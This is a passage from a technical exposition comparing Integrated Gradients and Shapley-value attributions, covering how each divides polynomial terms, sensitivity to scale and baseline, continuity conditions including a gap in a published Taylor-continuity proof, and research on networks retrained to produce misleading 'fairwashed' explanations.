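Each input therefore receives a fraction of the monomial's value equal to its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents. For a constant, this fraction is zero over zero. By convention, every input then receives zero, because a constant's derivative is zero and it adds nothing to the difference between $F(x)$ and $F(x')$.

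The sizes of the changes affect the value of the monomial but not the shares, which is why IG gave 50 to each input of $y_1y_2$ at $(1,100)$. At every point on the line, all inputs have covered the same fraction of their distance. When the distance each input has covered grows by 1%, a squared factor raises the product by about 2% and a factor to the first power raises it by 1%. These proportions are the same everywhere on the line, so the total is divided in the same proportions.

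The rule also explains why multiplying the derivatives at $x$ by the changes gave a total of 32 for the polynomial $2y_1+y_1^2y_2+y_1^2y_2y_3$, although the amount to divide was only 10. That calculation assigns $m_iM(x)$ to input $i$, so it counts each monomial $|m|$ times, where $|m|$ is the sum of its exponents. The three terms equal 2, 2 and 6 at $x$ and have exponent sums of 1, 3 and 4, so the total is $1\cdot2+3\cdot2+4\cdot6=32$.

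A cruder correction would shrink all the derivative scores by the same factor so that they add up to 10. Wang and Zhu (2002) discuss this as a cost-sharing method. It agrees with IG on any single monomial, but on the whole polynomial it gives (5.625, 2.5, 1.875) instead of (6.333, 2.167, 1.5), because it applies one correction to terms that require different ones. Since this method follows the exponent rule on monomials but isn't additive, the rule alone doesn't determine a polynomial's scores, and linearity is also needed.

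### Where the Shapley value differs

The Shapley value divides every monomial equally among the inputs that appear in it, for the same reason it divides a plain product equally. *Distributing Synergy Functions* credits this observation to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who made it in 1963 for games in which players are either present or absent.

| Term | Value | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
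| $2y_1$ | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| $y_1^2y_2$ | 2 | (1.333, 0.667, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| $y_1^2y_2y_3$ | 6 | (3, 1.5, 1.5) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Sum | 10 | (6.333, 2.167, 1.5) | (5, 3, 2) |

The squares on $y_1$ cause all of the disagreement. Without them, the two methods would give the same scores. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, prove that the methods agree on sums of functions of one input and on products of first powers, whatever the baseline. They also work out both sets of scores for $y_1y_2^2$. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that the scores of $y_1$ differ by

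$$\tfrac16\,(x_1-x'_1)(x_2-x'_2)^2.$$

Halving both changes therefore divides the disagreement by eight, and the choice of method hardly matters close to the baseline. Feng, Zhou and colleagues also fitted ReLU networks to 10,000 simulated data points from functions with known formulas. The networks introduced small disagreements where the true function had none, and did not make existing disagreements much larger.

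*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares many more methods in this way, by expanding the model into monomials around the baseline and finding what share of each monomial a method gives to each input. For functions that aren't polynomials, the expansion has infinitely many terms, so the comparison also needs a continuity property. Occlusion, for example, scores an input by how much the output falls when that input is set to its baseline value. This gives every input the full value of each monomial it appears in, so the polynomial's scores are 10, 8 and 6, which add up to 24.

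Deng and colleagues propose three conditions for a faithful method. The method must assign a term with one input entirely to that input, divide a term with several inputs only among those inputs, and distribute each such term in full and only once. Occlusion fails the last condition. IG and the Shapley value meet all three, so choosing between them requires another argument.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* uses the extreme example of $y_1^{100}y_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a zero baseline. The value to divide is $2^{101}$. IG gives $\frac{100}{101}$ of it to $y_1$ and $\frac1{101}$ to $y_2$, while the Shapley value gives half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal division "unsophisticated" for a function whose exponents are known to be so unequal.

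Small changes to the inputs support their judgement. Lowering $y_1$ by half a percent removes 39% of the output, while lowering $y_2$ by half a percent removes only half a percent of it. But setting either input to zero removes the whole output, so by that measure the two are equally important. The Shapley value depends only on complete removals, so the exponent doesn't affect how it divides the output. It is harder to settle from examples whether the exponent should affect the division, but there are two more general arguments that it should.

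### Counting factors as players

The monomial $y_1^2y_2$ is a product of three factors, $y_1\cdot y_1\cdot y_2$. Suppose that each factor is a separate player that can be switched on or off. The product is zero unless all three are on, so the players are interchangeable and each should get a third of the value. Two of the players are copies of $y_1$, so $y_1$ should get two thirds and $y_2$ one third, which is IG's division. In general, $m_i$ of the $|m|$ players are copies of input $i$, so input $i$ should get the share $m_i/|m|$.

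IG and the Shapley value agree on the three-player product because each player appears in it only once, but they differ when the copies of $y_1$ are merged into one input. Merging never changes a total under IG, because copies with the same baseline and actual value stay equal along the straight line, and by the chain rule the derivative with respect to $y_1$ is the sum of the derivatives with respect to its copies. Under the Shapley value, the copies together receive two thirds as separate players and half as one input.

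A spreadsheet may contain the same temperature reading in two columns, and a model may multiply them. IG gives the temperature the same total score whether the user explains the model with two columns or rewrites it to use one. With the Shapley value, copying the column can increase the temperature's total. According to Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, requirements of this kind, about merging and splitting players, are enough to single out the cost-sharing version of IG.

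The argument's weak point is that nobody can switch on one copy of $y_1$ without the other. Someone who prefers equal division can reply that $y_1$ is one input, however many times the formula uses it, and that the three-player game involves a different function.

Linking the Shapley value to IG by dividing each input into small pieces avoids this objection, because the pieces are parts of an amount, not appearances in a formula. *On the discrete version of the Aumann-Shapley cost-sharing method* (Sprumont, 2005) applies this approach to people who each order a whole number of units of some good, treating every unit as a player. Every partly completed order in the calculation is one that somebody could place.

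The same procedure can be followed exactly for $y_1^2y_2$ with a zero baseline. Cut each input into $k$ equal pieces and apply the Shapley value to the $2k$ pieces. When a piece of $y_2$ switches on, the number of pieces of $y_1$ that are already on is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $k$. Averaging the square of that number shows that the pieces of $y_2$ together receive the share

$$\frac13+\frac1{6k}.$$

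With one piece per input, this is the ordinary Shapley share of one half. Two pieces lower it to 41.7%, ten pieces lower it to 35%, and as $k$ grows it approaches IG's one third. So choosing between dividing a term equally and dividing it by exponents also means choosing whether each input is added all at once or a little at a time. Adding it all at once makes more sense for a light switch, and adding it gradually makes more sense for the brightness of a pixel.

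### Equal derivatives, equal scores

The second argument starts from a requirement in accounting and does not use copies or pieces. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, considers a firm whose products share common facilities. Depending on how the firm allocates the shared costs, product managers may be tempted to alter production to their own advantage. Young therefore requires that a product be charged less per unit if its marginal cost falls at every level of production, so that managers benefit from greater efficiency. Only one method that treats the products symmetrically meets this requirement, and that method became IG.

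*Symmetric monotonicity* is the version of the requirement that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use for attributions. Take two functions $F$ and $G$ and two inputs $i$ and $j$ that both differ from their baseline values. If

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}\le\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_j}$$

everywhere in the box with opposite corners $x'$ and $x$, then the scores $A_i(F)$ and $A_j(G)$ must satisfy

$$\frac{A_i(F)}{x_i-x'_i}\le\frac{A_j(G)}{x_j-x'_j}.$$

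The quantities in the second inequality are scores per unit of change. If the two derivatives are equal throughout the box, the inequality holds in both directions, so the scores per unit must be equal. The axiom also gives zero to any input that equals its baseline value.

That consequence is enough to divide $y_1y_2$ when the baseline is zero. The derivative of $y_1y_2$ with respect to $y_1$ is $y_2$, which is also the derivative of $\tfrac12y_2^2$ with respect to $y_2$. In $\tfrac12y_2^2$, $y_1$ receives nothing by dummy, so $y_2$ receives all of $\tfrac12x_2^2$ by completeness, or $\tfrac12x_2$ per unit. The score of $y_1$ in $y_1y_2$ must therefore also be $\tfrac12x_2$ per unit, or $\tfrac12x_1x_2$ in total, and $y_2$ receives the other half by completeness.

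The same comparison works for $y_1^2y_2$. Its derivative with respect to $y_2$ is $y_1^2$, which is also the derivative of $\tfrac13y_1^3$ with respect to $y_1$. The function $\tfrac13y_1^3$ depends only on $y_1$, so $y_1$ receives its whole value, which is $\tfrac13x_1^2$ per unit of $y_1$. So $y_2$ also receives $\tfrac13x_1^2$ per unit from $y_1^2y_2$. Its total is $\tfrac13x_1^2x_2$, a third of the term's value, and $y_1$ receives the other two thirds.

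The last term of the running example takes one more step. The derivative of $y_1^2y_2y_3$ with respect to $y_3$ is $y_1^2y_2$, which is also the derivative of $\tfrac13y_1^3y_2$ with respect to $y_1$. Comparing $\tfrac13y_1^3y_2$ with $\tfrac1{12}y_1^4$ shows that $y_2$ receives a quarter of the value of $\tfrac13y_1^3y_2$ and $y_1$ receives three quarters. The share of $y_1$ is $\tfrac14x_1^2x_2$ per unit of $y_1$, so $y_3$ receives $\tfrac14x_1^2x_2x_3$ from the original term, which is 1.5 at $(1,2,3)$, as in the table.

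Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove the general rule by induction. Each step compares a monomial with the one obtained by replacing one factor of input $i$ with a factor of the last input, $n$. Multiplying the new monomial by $m_i/(m_n+1)$ makes the two relevant derivatives equal. These replacements keep the sum of the exponents fixed and eventually leave only a power of the last input, whose scores follow from dummy and completeness. Working back from that power gives each input $i$ the share $m_i/|m|$. This part of the argument doesn't need linearity because the coefficients are carried through each step, as in the examples.

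The Shapley value satisfies the weaker axiom, which compares the same input in two functions, and fails only when the comparison is between different inputs. For example, the derivative of $\tfrac13y_1^3$ with respect to $y_1$ and the derivative of $y_1^2y_2$ with respect to $y_2$ are both $y_1^2$. For the first function, the Shapley value averages $y_1^2$ as $y_1$ goes from 0 to $x_1$, which gives $\tfrac13x_1^2$ per unit. For the second, $y_1$ is either 0 or $x_1$ when $y_2$ changes, so the average is $\tfrac12x_1^2$. The Shapley value treats an input's own change as gradual and every other input's change as sudden. IG treats them all as gradual, so it gives $\tfrac13x_1^2$ per unit in both cases, as symmetric monotonicity requires.

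That axiom has a clear purpose when the score is a manager's bill. It is less obvious why a unit of age and a unit of income should get the same score when a model has the same derivative for both. Changing the units of either one by a constant factor causes no problem, since the derivative and the score per unit change together. More drastic changes of scale alter the scores.

### What happens when the scale changes

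The cost of a floor is its area $y_1$ times the price per square metre $y_2$. A square floor with sides of 3 metres has an area of 9, so at a price of 4 it costs 36. With a zero baseline, IG divides $y_1y_2$ equally, giving 18 each to the area and the price. If we instead describe the floor by the length $u$ of its side, then $y_1=u^2$, the cost becomes $u^2y_2$, and IG gives 24 to the side and 12 to the price. The floor and its cost are the same, but the price's share has fallen from one half to one third.

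The Shapley value gives 18 and 18 both times. It uses only the costs with each input at its baseline or actual value, and relabelling those values doesn't change the costs. IG also uses the points in between. When the side grows steadily from 0 to 3, the area grows slowly at first and quickly later, so the path is curved when plotted in terms of area and price. Changing the scale of one input therefore amounts to choosing a different path.

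More extreme scales can produce almost any division. If $y_1=u^k$, the first input's share of $y_1y_2$ is $k/(k+1)$, which is 91% for $k=10$ and approaches 100% as $k$ grows. An analyst could therefore attribute most of the product to one input by choosing its scale.

Economists have debated whether this is acceptable. Sprumont (1996), in *Ordinal Cost Sharing*, proposes the axiom of *ordinality*, which requires shares to stay the same when a measuring scale is stretched or compressed in any way that preserves its order. The later published version of *Ordinal cost sharing* derives the cost-sharing form of the Shapley value from this axiom and notes that the method behind IG violates it. Koster (1998), in *Multi-Service Serial Cost Sharing*, contrasts ordinality with *scale invariance*, which covers only changes of unit, such as kilograms to tonnes. IG satisfies scale invariance. Its scores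 also stay the same when the zero point changes, provided that the baseline is converted too. A model that reads temperatures in Celsius therefore gives the same scores as an equivalent model in Fahrenheit.

Logarithms are the change of scale most likely to matter in practice, because analysts often use them for quantities such as income. Let $F=y_1y_2$, with baseline $(1,0)$ and input $(10,1)$. IG gives 4.5 to the first input and 5.5 to the second. If the model instead takes the natural logarithm of $y_1$ as its first input and computes the same output, the scores are 6.09 and 3.91, and the ranking reverses. The Shapley values are 4.5 and 5.5 on both scales.

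Images are less vulnerable to this than it may seem. If an image format raises every pixel's brightness to the same power, all the exponents in a monomial are multiplied by the same number, so their ratios don't change. With a black baseline, a straight path on one scale is also straight on the other, though the speed along it differs. The IG scores are therefore the same for any function of the pixels, not only for monomials. Only changes that affect some inputs differently from others, or a baseline that isn't black, can alter the scores.

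### What happens when the baseline moves

The exponents in the rule belong to distances from the baseline, so they depend on the baseline as well as the function. Take $F=y_1y_2$ at $(3,2)$. With baseline $(0,0)$, the output of 6 splits into (3, 3). If the baseline moves to $(1,0)$, there are still 6 units to divide, but the function is no longer a single monomial:

$$y_1y_2=(y_1-1)\,y_2+y_2.$$

The first term equals 4 at $(3,2)$ and is divided equally between the two inputs. The second equals 2 and goes entirely to $y_2$, so the scores are (2, 4).

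This is easier to defend than the effect of changing a scale. The new baseline already includes one of the three units of $y_1$, so $y_2$ alone accounts for the output that this unit makes possible. Feng, Zhou and colleagues prove that the two methods agree on such products at every baseline, so the Shapley value also changes from (3, 3) to (2, 4).

Higher powers spread over more terms. For $y_1^2y_2$ at $(3,2)$, the output is 18, and the zero baseline gives (12, 6). With baseline $(1,0)$ the function becomes

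$$(y_1-1)^2y_2+2(y_1-1)y_2+y_2,$$

and its terms are worth 8, 8 and 2. The IG scores are now 9.33 and 8.67, so the share of $y_1$ falls from 67% to 52%. A user who sees a square in a model's formula can't conclude that the squared input will receive twice the score of the other one. That is true only if the baseline is zero.

### When equal division is the better answer

The exponent rule assumes that equal steps on an input's scale are equal steps from absence to presence, and that all inputs take those steps together. Amounts of money satisfy this assumption well. Sundararajan and Najmi consider $(y_1+y_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$ with a zero baseline. The function depends only on the total, as a return on pooled investments might. It expands into four monomials:

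| Term | Value | IG | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1^3$ | 125 | (125, 0) | (125, 0) |
| $3y_1^2y_2$ | 75 | (50, 25) | (37.5, 37.5) |
| $3y_1y_2^2$ | 15 | (5, 10) | (7.5, 7.5) |
| $y_2^3$ | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Sum | 216 | (180, 36) | (170, 46) |

IG pays the investors in the ratio 5 to 1, the same ratio in which they invested. The Shapley value pays 46 to the small investor, who put in one sixth of the money, and this is hard to justify when every dollar contributes equally.

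The case for equal division is clearest when inputs can only be absent or present. Deng and colleagues use a scene classifier whose score for "study room" is $3b+2dlb$, where $b$, $d$ and $l$ are 1 if the picture contains a book, a desk and a lamp, and 0 otherwise. When all three are present, IG and the Shapley value both give 3.67 to the book and 0.67 each to the desk and the lamp. A classifier with the score $3b+2d^2lb$ would agree with the first on every possible picture, because $d^2=d$ when $d$ is 0 or 1. But IG would give 3.5 to the book, 1 to the desk and 0.5 to the lamp. The desk gains because IG depends on the model's outputs for values of $d$ between 0 and 1, which occur in no picture and which equal division ignores.

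IG also can't compute useful scores for models made of decision trees. Their output jumps from one constant to another, so its derivatives are zero or don't exist. Feng, Zhou and colleagues recommend the Shapley value for tabular data mainly because trees are so common there.

Equal division may also be better when people choose their own inputs and the scores determine what they pay. Suppose two people with demands $y_1$ and $y_2$ share a cost of $\min(y_1,y_2)$, with a zero baseline. If they demand 1 and 3, IG charges the whole cost of 1 to the first person. If the first person demands 4 instead, the cost rises to 3, but IG charges all of it to the second person, whose demand is now smaller. People could therefore save money by asking for more than they need. The Shapley value divides the cost equally in both cases, so the first person's charge would rise from 0.5 to 1.5.

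No adjustment to IG can remove this problem without giving up another of its properties. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, study cost-sharing methods that are additive and satisfy dummy. If such a method is also unaffected by the choice of units, it can guarantee that nobody pays less by demanding more, or charge everyone the same average price when the goods are interchangeable, as with the pooled dollars, but not both.

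## Continuity: when close functions receive close attributions

Linearity and the exponent rule determine the IG scores of every polynomial, but most neural networks are not polynomials. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, for example, is not a finite sum of powers. A linear method could therefore agree with IG on every polynomial and still assign all of $\sigma(y_1+y_2)$ to $y_1$. A continuity property rules this out by requiring a function and its good approximations to receive nearly the same scores. It is difficult to decide what counts as a good approximation.

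### The Taylor continuity condition

The *Taylor polynomial* of order $l$ at the baseline is the polynomial of degree at most $l$ that has the same value as $F$ at $x'$ and the same partial derivatives there, up to order $l$. Its formula is

$$T_l(y)=\sum_{|m|\le l}\frac{D^mF(x')}{m!}\,(y-x')^m.$$

The sum runs over all lists of exponents $m=(m_1,\dots,m_n)$ that add up to at most $l$. $D^mF$ is the derivative of $F$ taken $m_1$ times with respect to the first input, $m_2$ times with respect to the second and so on, and $m!$ is the product $m_1!\cdots m_n!$. Every term is a number times a monomial, so linearity and the exponent rule give the scores of $T_l$ without integration.

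Take $F=y_2e^{y_1}$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero. Its expansion begins

$$y_2+y_1y_2+\tfrac12y_1^2y_2+\tfrac16y_1^3y_2+\cdots$$

Up to order 2, the exponent rule gives scores of (0.5, 1.5). Adding the cubic term changes them to (0.833, 1.667), and the next two orders give (0.958, 1.708) and (0.992, 1.717). The IG formula applied directly to $F$ gives $(1,\,e-1)$, or (1, 1.718), so the scores of the approximations approach those of $F$.

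Lundstrom and Razaviyayn turned this behaviour into a requirement. Their *Taylor continuity condition* applies to a method $A$ that assigns scores to every real-analytic function on a box containing the input and the baseline. A function is real-analytic if it equals its Taylor series in some neighbourhood of each point. For every such function, the condition requires that

$$\lim_{l\to\infty}A(T_l)=A(F).$$

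They chose this class of functions because it includes many networks, such as those built from fully connected layers, residual layers, softmax, and smooth activation functions like the sigmoid, mish, and swish.

Their proof that IG meets the condition has a single step. The factor $x_i-x'_i$ is the same for $F$ and for all its Taylor polynomials, so only the integrals matter, and the proof needs

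$$\int_0^1\frac{\partial T_l}{\partial y_i}\,dt\;\longrightarrow\;\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}\,dt\qquad\text{as } l\to\infty,$$

where both derivatives are those at the point $x'+t(x-x')$. This holds if the derivatives of the Taylor polynomials converge *uniformly*, which means that the largest difference between $\partial T_l/\partial y_i$ and $\partial F/\partial y_i$ anywhere in the box shrinks to zero. The average difference along the line can't exceed the largest one, so it shrinks to zero as well.

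### Where the proof fails

The definition of a real-analytic function guarantees convergence only in some neighbourhood of the baseline, which may not contain the input. The 2023 proof nevertheless treats uniform convergence on the whole box as a known property of these functions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repeat the claim in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*.

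The sigmoid shows this with numbers that are easy to check. Its Taylor series at zero is

$$\sigma(z)=\frac12+\frac z4-\frac{z^3}{48}+\frac{z^5}{480}-\frac{17z^7}{80640}+\cdots$$

The functions $\sigma(y_1+y_2)$ and $\sigma(2y_1+2y_2)$ both treat $y_1$ and $y_2$ identically, so at $(1,1)$, with baseline $(0,0)$, each input's score is half of the change in output. The argument of $\sigma$, written $z$, is 2 for the first function and 4 for the second. With the order-3 Taylor polynomial of $\sigma$ around 0, each input's score for the second function is half of $\frac44-\frac{64}{48}$, or −0.167.

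| Score of each input | $\sigma(y_1+y_2)$ | $\sigma(2y_1+2y_2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor polynomial of order 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Order 3 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| Order 5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Order 7 | 0.187 | −0.827 |
| The function itself | 0.190 | 0.241 |

The first column converges to the right answer. In the second, each new term is about 1.6 times as large as the one before and has the opposite sign, so the scores swing increasingly widely. They are 1.97 at order 9 and −2.57 at order 11.

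The sigmoid has no finite value at the complex points $z=\pi i$ and $z=-\pi i$, where its denominator $1+e^{-z}$ is zero. A Taylor series converges only up to the nearest such point, so the sigmoid's series around $z=0$ converges when $|z|$ is less than $\pi$ and diverges when it is greater. This limit also applies to real values of $z$, even though the sigmoid is smooth at all of them.

No attribution method that satisfies completeness, including the Shapley value, can meet the condition as published. Completeness requires the scores for each Taylor polynomial to add up to that polynomial's change in value. For $\sigma(2y_1+2y_2)$, these changes are 1, −0.333, 1.8 and −1.654, which get further from the true change of 0.482. The condition is a premise of a theorem that singles out IG, so the theorem needs a corrected version of the condition.

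Even logistic regression, which applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum of its inputs, is a counterexample. If its probability is 0.5 at the baseline, the series diverges for every input with a probability above $\sigma(\pi) \approx 0.959$. Starting from a nonzero logit $z_0$ helps a little, because the distance to the nearest singularity grows from $\pi$ to $\sqrt{z_0^2+\pi^2}$. From a logit of −4, that distance is 5.09, but a logit of 4 is 8 away.

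*On approximating dropout noise injection* (2019) describes the same obstacle in the analysis of dropout, which sets randomly chosen inputs to zero during training. Earlier work had used a Taylor expansion to analyse dropout's effect on logistic regression. The expanded function's derivative is the sigmoid, so its series also converges only within a limited range, but dropout can shift the weighted sum by any amount. The paper concludes that such an expansion can't support a meaningful analysis of dropout.

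Larger weights shrink the range over which the series converges, since the series for $\sigma(wz)$ converges only up to $\pi/w$. *SHoP* (2023), which uses Taylor expansions of networks to solve differential equations, relates the $k$-th derivative of a network to the $k$-th power of its weights and warns that the series can diverge when the weights are far from zero. *HOPE* (2023) measured the derivatives of a five-layer network with random weights. When the range of the weights was small, the high-order derivatives were much smaller than the first derivative. When the range was a hundred times the smallest one tested, nearly all the derivatives had the same order of magnitude, and with still larger weights the high-order derivatives were far larger.

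A Taylor series can converge even when the derivatives are large, however, because its formula divides the $k$-th derivative by $k!$. The series for $\sin(10z)$ converges everywhere, although the function's $k$-th derivative can be as large as $10^k$. The sigmoid's derivatives grow roughly like $k!/\pi^k$, so dividing by $k!$ leaves terms that grow roughly like $(z/\pi)^k$, and the series diverges once $z$ exceeds $\pi$.

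Some other work on attribution also relies on Taylor polynomials. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) computes attributions for a polynomial instead of the network, on the assumption that the polynomial approximates the network well enough. Deng and colleagues expand to a finite order and keep an explicit error term, which is safer because a user can see when the approximation is poor. For $\sigma(2y_1+2y_2)$ at $(1,1)$, the error at order 7 is 2.14, more than four times the change in output that the scores should explain.

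### Restricting the functions

One repair is to restrict the condition to functions whose Taylor series at the baseline converges on a region slightly larger than the box. The published proof then works. Suppose the terms of the series stay below some number $K$ at a point slightly farther from the baseline than the box in every direction. Inside the box, distances from the baseline are smaller by at least some factor $r<1$, so a term of degree $k$ is at most $Kr^k$. Differentiating multiplies this bound by at most a constant times $k$, and the number of terms of degree $k$ grows only like a power of $k$. Since $r^k$ shrinks faster than any power of $k$ grows, the derivatives converge uniformly.

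Polynomials obviously qualify. So do *entire* functions, whose Taylor series converge everywhere, such as exponentials and sines. Common activation functions divide as follows:

| Activation function | Where its Taylor series at 0 converges |
|---|---|
| Polynomials, sine, Gaussian, exact GELU | everywhere |
| Sigmoid, softplus, swish | up to $\lvert z\rvert=\pi\approx3.14$ |
| Mish | up to $\lvert z\rvert\approx2.38$ |
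| Tanh | up to $\lvert z\rvert=\pi/2\approx1.57$ |

GELU multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. Software often replaces it with a tanh-based approximation, which is not entire.

Sums, products and compositions of entire functions are entire, so a network of fully connected and residual layers with exact GELU belongs to the restricted class, as long as the output being explained is a logit. Softmax and most normalisation layers divide by quantities that can be zero at complex inputs, which generally limits where the power series converges. Standard transformers contain both, so they fall outside the class even with GELU activations.

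IG does not require convergence on the whole box, because its scores use only derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For $\sigma(10y_1-10y_2)$ with a baseline of zero, the sigmoid's argument $z$ is 0 along the whole line to $(1,1)$, and the first Taylor polynomial gives the correct scores of (2.5, −2.5). The Shapley value also uses the output at $(1,0)$, where $z$ is 10 and the series diverges. A condition meant for all methods therefore has to cover the whole box.

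The restriction excludes sigmoid networks with ordinary weights, which were part of the reason for choosing real-analytic functions.

### Requiring the derivatives to converge

The other repair uses a different kind of approximation, because Taylor polynomials use information from a single point and can be very inaccurate far from it. A sequence of functions $G_1,G_2,\dots$ has *C1 convergence* to $F$ if the functions and all their first partial derivatives converge uniformly to $F$ and its corresponding derivatives on the box. The repaired condition requires $A(G_k)$ to converge to $A(F)$ whenever this happens.

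IG satisfies this condition because of a simple bound. If $F$ and $G$ have continuous first partial derivatives, then

$$\big|\mathrm{IG}_i(F)-\mathrm{IG}_i(G)\big|\le|x_i-x'_i|\,\max\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial y_i}-\frac{\partial G}{\partial y_i}\right|,$$

where the maximum is over the box. To prove it, use linearity to write the difference in scores as the score of $F-G$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(F)-\mathrm{IG}_i(G)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial(F-G)}{\partial y_i}\,dt.$$

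The bound holds because an average is never larger in size than the largest value averaged. If two models' derivatives with respect to a pixel differ by at most 0.01 and the pixel changes by 1, the pixel's two scores differ by at most 0.01. No smaller bound holds in general, because when $F-G=cy_i$ the scores differ by exactly $|c|\,|x_i-x'_i|$.

Polynomials can approximate every function with continuous first derivatives in this sense, by a classical extension of Weierstrass's approximation theorem. The scores of polynomials therefore determine the scores of all these functions, including the sigmoid with any weights. For example, one can approximate $\sigma(2y_1+2y_2)$ by a polynomial in $z$ whose slope equals the sigmoid's at equally spaced values of $z$ from 0 to 4. Three values give a cubic and a score of 0.229 for each input. Five give degree 5 and a score of 0.242, and seven give degree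 7 and 0.241, which is correct to three decimals. Taylor polynomials of the same degrees gave −0.167, 0.9 and −0.827.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use nearly the same technique in another proof, which derives IG from symmetric monotonicity. They approximate one partial derivative of $F$ by a polynomial, then integrate that polynomial to get another whose corresponding partial derivative is close to that of $F$. Symmetric monotonicity then implies that the score of $F$ lies between the scores of two polynomials. This argument doesn't use a Taylor series, so the gap doesn't affect it.

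C1 continuity gives no reason to prefer IG to competing methods. The same bound holds for every path method whose path does not depend on the function and moves each input from its baseline to its actual value without turning back. It also holds for averages of such methods, including the Shapley value. The condition only extends a division rule from polynomials to other functions, so the rule itself has to be chosen on other grounds.

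It does exclude some methods, though. *Guided Integrated Gradients* moves the inputs with the smallest derivatives first, so its path can change abruptly. Suppose that it moves one input at a time, and let

$$F=(1+c)\,y_1+y_2+y_1y_2$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. If $c$ is slightly positive, $y_2$ moves first and the scores are close to (2, 1). If $c$ is slightly negative, $y_1$ moves first and they are close to (1, 2). An arbitrarily small change in the model, with an equally small change in its derivatives, moves a whole unit of credit from one input to the other. IG gives scores close to (1.5, 1.5) in both cases.

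### Why close outputs are not enough

A natural hope is that two models with nearly the same outputs should receive nearly the same scores, whatever their derivatives. IG doesn't satisfy this stronger condition. Take any model of two inputs and add

$$h(y)=\frac1k\sin\big(k(y_1-y_2)\big).$$

The sine lies between −1 and 1, so adding $h$ changes no output by more than $1/k$. The partial derivatives of $h$ are $\cos(k(y_1-y_2))$ and $-\cos(k(y_1-y_2))$. The two inputs are equal everywhere on the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so the derivatives there are 1 and −1. Adding $h$ therefore raises the score of $y_1$ by 1 and lowers the score of $y_2$ by 1, for every value of $k$.

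If the original model is $y_1+y_2$, its scores go from (1, 1) to (2, 0). With $k=1{,}000$, no output changes by more than 0.001, and the outputs on the line don't change at all. Multiplying $h$ by 100 and raising $k$ to 100,000 moves the scores to (101, −99), while still changing no output by more than 0.001.

Close outputs do guarantee close total scores. By completeness, the scores of $h$ add up to $h(x)-h(x')$, so if the outputs of two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the totals of their scores differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Any large shift in one score must therefore be offset by shifts in others, as with the 1 and the −1 here.

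The Shapley value has the stronger guarantee. It averages differences between outputs and uses no derivatives, so when two functions' outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, each input's scores differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. For the small sine, the Shapley values of the two inputs are $\sin(k)/k$ and $-\sin(k)/k$, which approach zero as $k$ grows. But because it uses only these output differences, the Shapley value doesn't reflect what the function does between the baseline and the actual input.

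IG needs some limit on how sharply the functions bend. Suppose that the outputs of $F$ and $G$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, and that the second derivative of $F-G$ with respect to $y_i$ never exceeds $M$ in size. Moving $y_i$ by a step $s$ changes $F-G$ by at most $2\varepsilon$. Its slope can't then be larger than

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{s}+\frac{sM}{2},$$

where the second part allows for the slope to change during the step. The step $s=2\sqrt{\varepsilon/M}$ makes this as small as possible, if the box has room for it, and the sum becomes $2\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$. The IG scores of input $i$ therefore differ by at most $2|x_i-x'_i|\sqrt{\varepsilon M}$. With outputs within 0.001 and $M=10$, that is 0.2 per unit of change in the input. For the small sine, $\varepsilon=1/k$ and $M=k$, so the bound stays at 2 however close the outputs become.

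*Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) identifies the sharp bending, or large curvature, of networks as an important reason that explanations change when someone alters the input slightly. It reduces the problem by smoothing the function used for the explanation, without altering the model.

### Models built to mislead

Researchers have built real networks that behave like the small sine, with nearly unchanged predictions and very different explanations. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, begin with a bank that scores loan applicants by gender and income. The logit is 0.9 times gender (1 for men, −1 for women) plus 0.1 times income, so the model discriminates heavily. The bank now adds taxes as a third input. In the example everyone pays 40% of income in tax, so the bank can also add

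$$1000\,(0.4\cdot\text{income}-\text{taxes})$$

to the logit without changing any real applicant's result.

With a baseline of zero, the IG scores of the original logit for a man with a scaled income of 1 and scaled taxes of 0.4 are 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. After the change, they are 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes. The total is still 1 and gender's score is unchanged, but a chart of absolute percentages would show gender at only 0.1%.

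Unlike the functions in the small sine example, the bank's two models agree on every real applicant but not on the whole box. For a man who earned 1 and paid no tax, the logits would be 1 and 401. Test data contain no such person, so no accuracy test would reveal the difference. Anders and colleagues prove that if the data occupy a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space, then for every classifier there is another that agrees with it on the entire surface but whose derivatives there are close to almost any chosen pattern. The theorem covers the plain derivative, the derivative times the input, and a version of a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It doesn't cover IG, whose line usually leaves the surface.

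Their experiments do include IG. They retrained image classifiers on three standard datasets to reproduce the original network's outputs while making the explanation of every image look like the number 42. The similarity between the explanations and this target was about 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. The mean squared difference between the old and new output probabilities was about 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percentage points. A single manipulated network gave misleading explanations under IG and the two simpler derivative-based methods.

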